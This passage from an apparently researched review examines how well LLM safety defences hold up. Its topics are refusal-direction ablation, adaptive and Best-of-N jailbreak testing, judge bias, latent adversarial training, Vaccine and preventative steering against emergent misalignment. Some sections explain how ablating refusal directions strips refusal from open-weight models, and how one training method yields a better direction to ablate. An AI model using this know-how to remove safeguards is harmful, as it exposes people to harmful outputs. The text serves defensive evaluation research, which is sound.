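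These OR-Bench figures need some caution because the same group's results for latent adversarial training differ between two papers, but error is unlikely to explain all of an increase of more than 40 percentage points. Circuit breakers reduced accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K by less than two percentage points on both models, so a test of ability would again have missed most of the damage.

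Fail-closed alignment has not had a comparable test. Testing Coalson and Hong's models on OR-Bench would show whether the models have learned to recognize harmless questions in general or mainly those in the style of XSTest.

### Adaptive and multi-turn testing

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, uses held-out attacks to test whether a defence's protection extends across a stated range of attacks, and adaptive attacks to test whether the defence has merely changed which attack works. A defence can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, if it blocks every attack in a standard collection by making one kind of reply unlikely, an attacker who knows this can aim for another kind.

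Published adaptive tests have gone badly for defences in general:

- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.
- *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which adaptive attacks systematically bypassed leading defences that act on a model's internal representations.
- Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that human testers who could hold a conversation with the model broke four defences markedly more often than six automated attacks did.

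These results don't give a failure rate for every defence in this comparison, but they make it unwise to treat a low rate on fixed prompts as a reliable upper limit. Three of the attacks Coalson and Hong tested went beyond fixed prompts by optimising against each defended model. But none of their attacks used knowledge of how fail-closed alignment works, human testers or multi-turn conversations.

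Adapting an attack to the defence can also have a moderate effect, as with Chen and colleagues' steering defence. Reporting results with and without adaptation is useful because the difference shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

### Zero successes in 200 attempts

Many entries in the full results are 0.0%, which is less reassuring than it looks. Coalson and Hong give a 95% confidence interval for each rate, using a formula called the Wilson interval. When an attack fails on all $n$ requests, the upper end of the interval is

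$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 200 requests this is $3.84 / 203.84$, or 1.9%, so a true success rate of one request in 60 would be compatible with the data.

Detecting small differences between good defences requires much larger tests. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 2.1% against one defence and 1.6% against another. If each defence were tested on a separate sample, researchers would need about 11,000 requests per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both defences on the same requests can reduce this number, and combining results from many attacks and models also helps, but comparisons this close still tend to be inconclusive.

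Beyer and colleagues point out that the usual collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a fraction of them. They also present the opposing view that small samples are adequate when an effect is large. A small sample is enough to show that a fall from 28% to 2% is real, but ranking the defences that reach 2% requires a larger one.

Repeated attempts can turn a tiny success rate into a large one. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

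$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, a test of one attempt on each of 200 requests would usually find no successes, but 1,000 attempts at the same request would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real requests differ in how vulnerable they are, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Coalson and Hong tested this kind of persistence with Best-of-N, which tried thousands of variations of each request. Fail-closed alignment reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% of requests on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. The defended models had refused all 200 requests when they were plainly worded. Latent adversarial training performed similarly, with rates of 20% and 10% on the two models, while CAT did much worse on Gemma2-2B, at 48%.

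### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Larger samples don't correct for an automated judge's bias. Beyer and colleagues illustrate this with a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated about 88% of o1's replies and 79% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). When people rated the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). The automated judge made more mistakes about Claude than about o1. The original comparison also relied on larger private tests, and Beyer and colleagues don't dispute its overall conclusion.

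They also compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies from 25 models. The difference between the judges' attack success rates varied greatly, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so changing the judge can change the rankings.

Defences are especially likely to cause judging errors because they change how a model writes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Refusals often include apologies, so a judge might rate a defended model as safer because of its tone. The effect may be a different size in Coalson and Hong's results, because their judge classifies one reply at a time and the judges in that study compared two sources. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence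 use more than one judge and check about 100 replies by hand.

Errors in an attack's code can distort results just as much. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the recommended system prompt, varied from 71% to 85% across reasonable implementations. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, mishandling a single token reduced the rate from 91% to 63%. A mistake like this makes the model look safer, so a developer pleased with the result has little reason to look for it.

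### Training runs, controls and larger models

The confidence intervals in this comparison cover only how much the results might change with other requests, not how much they might change if Coalson and Hong trained the same defence again. Training involves chance, and the random noise results of Gu and colleagues varied a great deal with the seed. Training each defence three or more times would show whether the 21.5% rate on Gemma2-9B is a property of the method or an unlucky run.

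A convincing test would also include a control trained on the same data without the perturbation, as Yu and colleagues did for ReFAT. The refusal training in this comparison can't serve as that control because it used different data from the other methods.

Coalson and Hong estimate that they used about 5,200 GPU hours, 6% for training and 80% for generating jailbreak prompts. Fail-closed alignment needs about two forward and two backward passes per weight update, compared with one of each for DeepRefusal and 11 of each for CAT and latent adversarial training. Even a defence that needs a lot of compute to train may need more to test properly, so it's easy to see why researchers settle for a few attacks and one training run.

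The largest model in this comparison has 14 billion parameters, as does the largest that Hu and colleagues trained. Arditi and colleagues found the underlying weakness in models with up to 72 billion, but that doesn't show that the same repairs would work at that size. Extrapolating from smaller models is risky. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict robustness. One defence, which paraphrases the prompt before the model sees it, reduced attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate went from 50% to 60%. The Mistral figures are provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge.

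Coalson and Hong also left out reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering. They note that such models learn differently and may refuse through mechanisms that no single direction captures, in which case a method that removes directions might have little to remove.

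## Does training remove the weakness or move it?

A trained model that resists an attack may no longer depend on any single refusal direction, or it may depend on a new one that the test missed. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations and found something closer to a third outcome, in which refusal stayed roughly where it was and became easier to locate.

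### Refusal after latent adversarial training

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model with its ordinary supervised safety training, a copy trained further with perturbed embeddings, and a copy trained further with perturbed activations at layer 4. They trained both copies with the code of Casper and colleagues, which uses an untargeted adversary.

They then paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair. A singular value decomposition shows how far these differences agree. It finds the unit vector $v_1$ that captures as much as possible of the differences' total squared length, then a perpendicular vector $v_2$ that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the share that belongs to component $k$ is

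$$s_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \sum_i (v_k \cdot d_i)^2$$

Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their total squared length is 20, and the first component, $v_1 = (1, 0)$, captures 18 of it, or 90%. The average difference, $(3, 0)$, points the same way. So when the differences largely agree, the first component is almost the same as the usual refusal direction.

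The first component captured 49% of the total in the original model, 44% after embedding training and 54% after latent training. The second captured about 5% in the first two models but 20% in the latently trained one. Together, the two components accounted for 74% after latent training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that a single vector now approximates refusal better. The rise from 49% to 54% supports this only modestly, because most of the change is in the second component. Like the usual refusal direction, the components may also partly reflect the prompts' subject matter.

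The ablation test is more informative. Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction from each model at layer 14 and ablated it at every layer, using 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model still refused, so a higher figure means a more robust model.

| Model | Original model's direction | Latently trained model's direction | Model's own direction |
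|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Embedding training | 24.0 | 13.7 | 38.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 25.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The latently trained model did worst when each model was tested against its own direction. Abbas and colleagues call it notably worse than the original, but the gap of 3.5 percentage points could easily be chance. It did worst partly because its direction was the most effective. When all three models were tested against the same direction, the latently trained one refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained model was small.

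Testing a model only against its own direction can make training look more effective than it was. The embedding-trained model refused 38.1% of requests with its own direction ablated, but only 13.7% with the direction from the latently trained model, so its own direction was evidently a poor one to attack. If we count only the most damaging direction for each model, the latently trained model comes out ahead, but it still refused only 16.9% of requests.

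A direction from the latently trained model also works so well on the original model that it was probably a better estimate of something the original already used. The best layer for computing the direction was the same in all three models, which gives no sign that refusal had moved to another layer. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, reported a shift in the peak layer after their own training.

Abbas and colleagues tested only one model and one untargeted version of latent adversarial training, so their result may not apply to the method in general. Coalson and Hong studied a Llama2-7B trained with a targeted version at several layers. When they ablated a newly computed direction in that model, it gave harmful replies to only 7% of requests.

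### Why refusal concentrates

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, and Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps to concentrate refusal in a few directions. During training, the gradient of the loss on the first token of the reply, taken at the last layer, is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector the model uses to score token $k$, $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token, and $r$ is the first token of the refusal. Training moves the activation against $g$, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector.

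Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the part that the first component captures. This equals $1/s_1$, so it is 1 when all the vectors are parallel. For the first tokens of the refusals, it is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token, so four equally common first tokens give a stable rank of 4.

To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, but varied whether the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals under ablation. Because the experiment changed the openings directly, it is better evidence of a cause than a comparison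 of finished models.

The shares from Abbas and colleagues fit this pattern. They imply stable ranks of 2.3 for the embedding-trained model, 2.0 for the original and 1.9 for the latently trained one. The models' refusal rates after ablation of their own directions follow the same order. But the embedding-trained model lost its advantage when a better direction was ablated. A high stable rank may therefore protect a model only because the usual average then gives a poor estimate of the direction to remove. The same could be true of Labunets's models, which were tested only with that estimate.

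Labunets also ablated only one direction at a time. A model that spreads refusal over four directions might keep refusing when one is removed but stop when all four are. Labunets doesn't expect varied openings to be a complete defence.

### Three training methods compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method determines how a model computes refusal. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: supervised training, preference training (ORPO), and reasoning-augmented training, which is supervised training on replies that first justify treating the request as safe or harmful.

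Each cell shows the success rate of 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, followed by the over-refusal rate on XSTest, both in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
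| Preference | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Preference training gave the lowest jailbreak rate on every model, and supervised training gave the highest over-refusal. The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues say that only the training objective varied. Preference training used 11,179 prompts that they had assembled separately, while the other methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from the data.

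In all three models, the refusal directions after supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training.

To see which parts of a model produce refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt but replaced one activation with its counterpart from a harmless prompt. Let $L$ be the model's score for the likeliest refusal token minus its score for the likeliest compliant one. The effect of the replacement is

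$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

If $L$ is 4 on the harmful prompt, $-6$ on the harmless one and $-1$ after patching, then $\Delta = 0.5$, and the patched part of the model accounts for half of the difference in $L$. A negative $\Delta$ means that the part works against refusal.

After supervised training, the strongest component in Llama was a single attention head that worked against refusal ($-0.33$). After reasoning-augmented training, the strongest was the small per-token network in layer 31 (+0.90). In Gemma, supervised and preference training spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested, at 0.24 to 0.47 each, while reasoning-augmented training made the effect uneven. In Qwen, the per-token networks had the strongest effect after every type of training.

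### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues want a safety-trained model to have three properties: no small group of components controls refusal, steering the model towards safety preserves its general ability, and a developer can correct its safety behaviour with small, local edits. None of their nine trained models had all three, and they call this a trilemma.

They tested the last two properties by adding refusal directions to activations. The best result was on Gemma after reasoning-augmented training, where steering at layers 22 to 26 cut jailbreak success from 36.0% to 17.2% and barely changed accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. On Qwen after supervised training, steering cut jailbreak success from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. Llama's accuracy fell to 4% or less under moderate steering, whatever the training. Its accuracy before steering was only 28.5% to 35.5%,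 and guessing among four options would give 25%, so the test was already a poor measure of Llama's abilities.

More local edits, which change the output of a single attention head, mostly failed. On Gemma after supervised training, they hardly affected jailbreak success. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other heads compensated because the heads all had similar effects. On Llama, the edits made the output incoherent.

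Some of these failures may come from the code. An edit of strength zero should leave a model unchanged, yet on Llama it made the model repeat the question. At strength zero in the layer-level tests, Qwen's accuracy after preference training was 49.5% in one set-up and 57.0% in another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention can alter the baseline. They also tried head-level edits on only three of the nine models, none of which had reasoning-augmented training.

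The experiments don't establish that the three properties conflict, though the word "trilemma" suggests they do. Nguyen and colleagues fault preference training for over-refusal and reasoning-augmented training for the extra text needed to write out the reasoning. Both are real drawbacks, but neither is part of the three properties as they define them. The experiments show only that three common methods did not produce all three properties together in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

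Their first property also differs from the weakness that ablation exposes. Many components can write to the same direction, so a model can spread refusal evenly over its components and still lose it when someone removes that direction. Gemma seems to be in this position after preference training. Editing one head did not reduce its over-refusal, but steering whole layers away from refusal cut it from 31.6% to 20.4%. Jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ablate the refusal directions of their models, so we don't know whether the models with evenly spread refusal would have kept refusing.

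### Safety from the start of training

A model can also learn safety earlier, from its pretraining data. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ablated refusal directions in published versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. "Abliteration" is a popular name for directional ablation. Each version had a different mixture of safety ingredients in its pretraining data. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation, and used GPT-5 to label each reply as a refusal or not.

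| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text and unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| The same, with labels marking harmful content | Changed little |
| The same, with refusal dialogues instead of labels | Fell less than without them |
| All of these ingredients | Changed least |

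Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining ingredients spreads safety signals through the model's representations, while training on refusals alone is fragile. They didn't measure how widely the signals spread, and none of the versions had refusal dialogues as its only safety ingredient. Refusal held up better under ablation in the version that added these dialogues to the rewritten text, which is, if anything, evidence against their claim about refusal training.

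The attack may have been weak. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each group's average from its activations, pooled the two groups and took the direction of greatest variation. For example, if the harmful activations are $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ and the harmless ones are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, both groups become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ after the subtraction. The direction of greatest variation is then $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the difference between the groups. If the code follows this description, the procedure discards the difference that the usual method relies on.

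Ablating the direction reduced refusals in several models, including Llama-3.3-70B, but had no effect on Qwen3-14B. That could mean either that Qwen3-14B is robust or that the direction was poor. The ranking of the SmolLM2 versions is also uncertain, because the test used only 50 harmful prompts and one training run per mixture. Repeating the test with directions computed in several ways would show whether the labels protect refusal.

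### The attacker's edit and the developer's edit

A model that resists unwanted edits may also resist useful ones. Suppose refusal depends on a score of 12. If one component supplies all 12 points, an attacker can erase them with a single edit, and a developer who wants to reduce over-refusal can adjust them just as easily. If 12 components supply one point each, a single edit by either the attacker or the developer changes the score by only one point.

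*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of resistance. The researchers steered models off topic while the models were answering questions. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, said something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still active. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this could protect a model from harmful manipulation but could equally interfere with steering meant to make it safer, since the model can't distinguish between the two. The rate is low, and it was lower in smaller models, so for now the finding is mainly a warning that stronger resistance could interfere with safety steering.

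Robustness to small edits rules out only the simplest corrections. A developer can still retrain the model, or edit many components at once using the original training data, which most attackers cannot do. This advantage shrinks for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it too.

### A single point of failure or a better handle?

Abbas and colleagues found that one vector captures the refusal mechanism well, which makes refusal easy to remove. But a developer could also monitor that vector as a clear signal and use it to precisely adjust how cautious the model is.

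However, the original model already had this single point of failure. When the direction from the latently trained model was ablated, the original model refused only 10.8% of requests, fewer than the latently trained model did. Latent training does seem to have given attackers a better tool, because the direction it revealed also worked on related models. Someone with an open model could run this training just to find a better direction to ablate.

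The hopeful reading has indirect support, since a direction that controls refusal in three related models is probably a better estimate of the mechanism than one that works poorly even on the model it came from. But Abbas and colleagues didn't build a monitor from it, and in their plots of the activations, harmful and harmless prompts were harder to tell apart after latent training, which gives some reason for doubt. A monitor would also have trouble with jailbreak prompts, because these suppress the refusal direction and would lower the signal. Monitoring the separate direction for harmfulness might avoid this problem.

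Which reading matters more depends on who can access the activations. If a company keeps its model private, users can't ablate anything, so a concentrated representation of refusal is less of a risk and may help the company's staff. If the weights are public, every improvement in locating refusal helps attackers at least as much as it helps defenders.

### Telling removal from relocation

A useful first test ablates the direction from before training, then a direction computed afterwards, both on the trained model.

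| Old direction ablated | New direction ablated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fails | Refusal fails | The weakness stayed where it was |
| Refusal holds | Refusal fails | The weakness moved |
| Refusal fails | Refusal holds | The new direction is a poor estimate |
| Refusal holds | Refusal holds | Training removed the weakness, or the search missed it |

The latently trained model of Abbas and colleagues fits the first row, and their embedding-trained model is closest to the third. DeepRefusal with light ablation during training fits the second, as does the repair in the two-coordinate example. The fourth row is hard to interpret because a failed search looks the same as a real repair.

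A defence can exploit this ambiguity. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a method that adds a decoy signal to harmful prompts, so that the usual averages point to the decoy and ablating it leaves refusal intact. When attackers estimated the direction again, their success rate returned to 65%. A developer who ran only the standard test would have put this model in the fourth row.

Comparing the old and new directions by angle is not enough either, because a model can come to depend more on a direction that hardly moves. Labunets followed OLMo 2 through its published training stages and found that the refusal direction stayed closely aligned from supervised training onwards, yet ablating it did much more damage after the later stages.

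Adding the old direction tests whether it is still enough to cause a refusal. If it isn't, the model may have lost the mechanism or may now represent refusal along a different direction. This test can't show whether refusal depends on the direction, because a model with several independent mechanisms would refuse when any one of them was activated and would still refuse if it lost one.

To tell whether training has repaired the weakness or the test has missed a direction, researchers would have to remove several newly found directions together and check that the model still answers harmless questions under the same ablation. The ten-direction test on fail-closed models used directions from training, not new ones. Abbas, Labunets and Agnihotri and their colleagues all ablated one direction at a time, so even their most robust models have not been tested this way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*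 (2026) makes the related point that researchers cannot tell from internal measurements whether a model's replies are safe, or from safe replies what has changed inside it.

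## Can known directions protect a model during later fine-tuning?

Safety training is rarely the last change to a model's weights. Developers fine-tune their models for new tasks, some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Any of this training can weaken refusal, even when nobody intends it. Researchers have tried preparing the model during safety training so that its refusals survive later changes, and intervening during the later training using a direction that represents the behaviour they want to prevent.

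### How further training weakens refusal

Fine-tuning changes weights, but those changes affect a reply through the activations. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$. The output becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

For the layers that follow, this is equivalent to a latent perturbation $\Delta W x$. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu), which introduces a defence of the same name, measured this drift by comparing a model's activations on the same safety examples before and after fine-tuning. Both the drift and the share of harmful replies grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The paper concludes that drift causes the loss of safety, which is plausible, but the harmful data could have caused both independently.

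Training on harmless data can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though training on harmful data had a larger effect. But in the *Vaccine* experiments, harmless data alone did little to reduce safety. The choice of examples may explain the difference. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues (2024) found that harmless examples weaken safety when their activations or gradients resemble those of harmful data.

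After this training, a model may keep its refusal signal and still not refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tracked how strongly each layer's activations favoured refusing or complying. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. The study also replaced an aligned model's final-layer activations with those of the fine-tuned model, which removed the refusal. This second result is weaker evidence, because the final layer's activations almost determine the next token.

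*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found a similar pattern in five models with a steering edit built into their weights. The edit persisted through routine fine-tuning even in runs where the steered behaviour reverted. So preserving a direction, or an edit that acts on it, doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last.

### Preparing the model with Vaccine

*Vaccine* treats future fine-tuning as an unknown perturbation and trains the model to withstand it. It doesn't use a known direction or assume anything about the later data. Each weight update takes two passes through the model. In the first pass, the optimiser computes how the loss on safe replies responds to the activations $e_l$ at every layer $l$. It then constructs the perturbation

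$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L}{\big\|\big(\nabla_{e_1} L, \dots, \nabla_{e_K} L\big)\big\|}$$

where $K$ is the number of layers and $\rho$ is the total length of the perturbation over all of them. Layers where the loss is more sensitive get a larger share. In the second pass, the optimiser adds $\epsilon_l$ to each layer's activations, computes the loss again and updates the weights to reduce it. The method is close to latent adversarial training with a search of only one step. On Llama2-7B, the extra pass doubled the time per update from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but a company would pay this cost only once, however many customers later fine-tuned the model.

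Huang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning the prepared Llama2-7B on SST2, a sentiment-classification task, with different amounts of harmful data mixed in. The table gives the percentage of the model's replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Data for the later fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| A small share harmful | 52.6 | 42.8 |
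| The largest share tested | 60.0 | 56.6 |

The main improvement is the 9.8-point gap in the second row, but the gap was already 6.2 points with harmless data. Training on that data hardly affected the *Vaccine* model, whose rate was 43.8% beforehand, so it was probably safer from the start. As the harmful share rose from zero to the largest amount, the rate increased by 14.2 points with *Vaccine* and by 11.4 points with ordinary training. *Vaccine* seems to have helped against small amounts of harmful data but not large ones.

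More than two in five of each model's replies were also judged unsafe at the start. A model that refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests would be a better test. With harmless data, accuracy on the new task was only slightly lower with *Vaccine* (92.6%) than without it (94.2%).

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only selected layers, mainly to save memory. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead simulates the later fine-tuning directly. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model for a few steps, as an attacker would, and trains the model to stay safe afterwards. This accounts for changes that perturbing the activations leaves out, since fine-tuning also alters the later layers that must turn the activations into a refusal.

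### Removing an unwanted direction while the model learns

A developer who runs the later training can intervene in it directly. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which finds directions that represent the unwanted concept and ablates them throughout training so that the model learns its new task without that concept. ReFAT and DeepRefusal also ablate during training, but they remove the refusal direction so that the model learns to refuse without it.

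*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the same kind of intervention on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf ran the original model on identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing a reckless speaker and once with an instruction describing a cautious one. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker and not the content.

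Without the intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0% and made the answers more coherent. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, so the effect depended on which directions were removed.

However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. An intervention that stops a model from learning anything will also stop it from learning something bad, so this experiment doesn't show that a developer can block harmful learning while preserving useful learning.

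Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed the tests in *Inoculation Adapters* around that problem. Each of their nine set-ups used data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than concept ablation between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and the comparison somewhat favoured preventative steering, because in the four set-ups on emergent misalignment Riché and colleagues reported the best of three steering vectors but describe only one version of concept ablation.

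*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a related method, which penalises the model for strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. Across six fine-tuning domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting task performance. But misalignment returned when training continued long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

### Adding the unwanted direction instead

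Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the opposite approach, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Like the refusal direction, the vector for an unwanted trait is a difference between average activations, in this case between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The developer adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the trait, and stops adding it after training.

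*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using malicious answers as training data. A judge scored the trained models for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with preventative steering. With milder data, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length hardly helped.

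To test whether preventative steering also interferes with other learning, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write in capitals. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50.8% of the time after preventative steering. Stronger steering suppressed the malice almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals. The protection also varied by trait. On the same model, steering reduced a score for hallucination, or making things up, only from 99.3 to 86.0.

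In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on more useful training data, 1,000 facts about events after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's original training. Learning these facts also made the model more likely to invent answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Preventative steering strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level left accuracy at 79%. Steering against hallucination after training, while the model was in use, left it at 37%. Preventative steering didn't lower scores on the knowledge test MMLU, so testing with MMLU alone would not have revealed the 14-point loss in accuracy on the new facts.

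### Why opposite operations can have the same effect

Let $a$ be the component of an activation along the trait direction, and let $z$ be the component that the later layers receive. Suppose $a$ starts at 1 and the training loss is $(z - 5)^2$, so the model fits the data best when $z = 5$. If training can change only $a$, the outcomes are as follows.

| Intervention during training | Initial $z$ | Final $a$ |
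|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Add 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Ablate the component | 0 | 1 |

Without an intervention, training raises $a$ to 5, so the model acquires the trait. Adding 4 already brings $z$ to the value that fits the data, so training leaves $a$ unchanged. Adding 6 overshoots that value, so training lowers $a$ to compensate, and the trait is weaker than it was originally once the developer stops adding the vector. Ablation keeps $z$ at zero whatever the value of $a$, so changing $a$ can't reduce the loss.

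Adding 4 brings the loss to zero, which leaves the model nothing to learn, but ablation leaves the loss at 25. In a real model, training could then reduce the loss in another way, perhaps by making the model represent the trait along a different direction. This may be why concept ablation did worse on average than preventative steering. *BLOCK-EM* reports evidence consistent with such rerouting in the runs where misalignment returned, although it penalised features instead of ablating directions.

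The measurements by Grant and colleagues fit the third row well. The training signal pushed activations towards the "evil" direction without steering and away from it with steering. After training, the steered model's own activations lay further from that direction than the original model's. Grant and colleagues also forced this part of the training signal to point away from "evil" without adding a vector. The score after one pass through the data was then 0.5, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training.

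However, a model can evidently learn the trait without any direct push along the known direction, which the example doesn't account for. When Grant and colleagues entirely removed the part of the signal that pushes activations along the trait direction, the score was still 89.6. Nadaf likewise found that removing the directions from the weight gradient, instead of from the activations, made no difference. Ablating the activations may work because it also prevents later layers from using what the activations already contain along those directions.

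### What preventative steering does to refusal

These methods target character traits, so their effect on refusal must be tested separately. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination, with and without preventative steering. They then measured attack success on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

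| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering protected refusal far better than it prevented hallucination, which stayed at 70% or more in every model. One possible reason is that a model often avoids making up an answer by declining to give one. Joad and colleagues found that directions for several kinds of refusal, including refusals of questions too vague to answer, had similar effects on behaviour. Training that compensates for an added hallucination vector might therefore also strengthen refusal. Comparing the hallucination vector with the refusal direction would be a simple first check.

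Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success did not change overall, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores moved by no more than 2.1 points in any series of tests, so someone checking only MMLU would have missed these changes.

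Each result comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues didn't test a random vector. They also don't report attack success for the models before fine-tuning. The large difference between the hallucination and sycophancy data suggests that the hallucination data eroded refusal, but without that baseline we can't tell how much of the loss the steering reversed.

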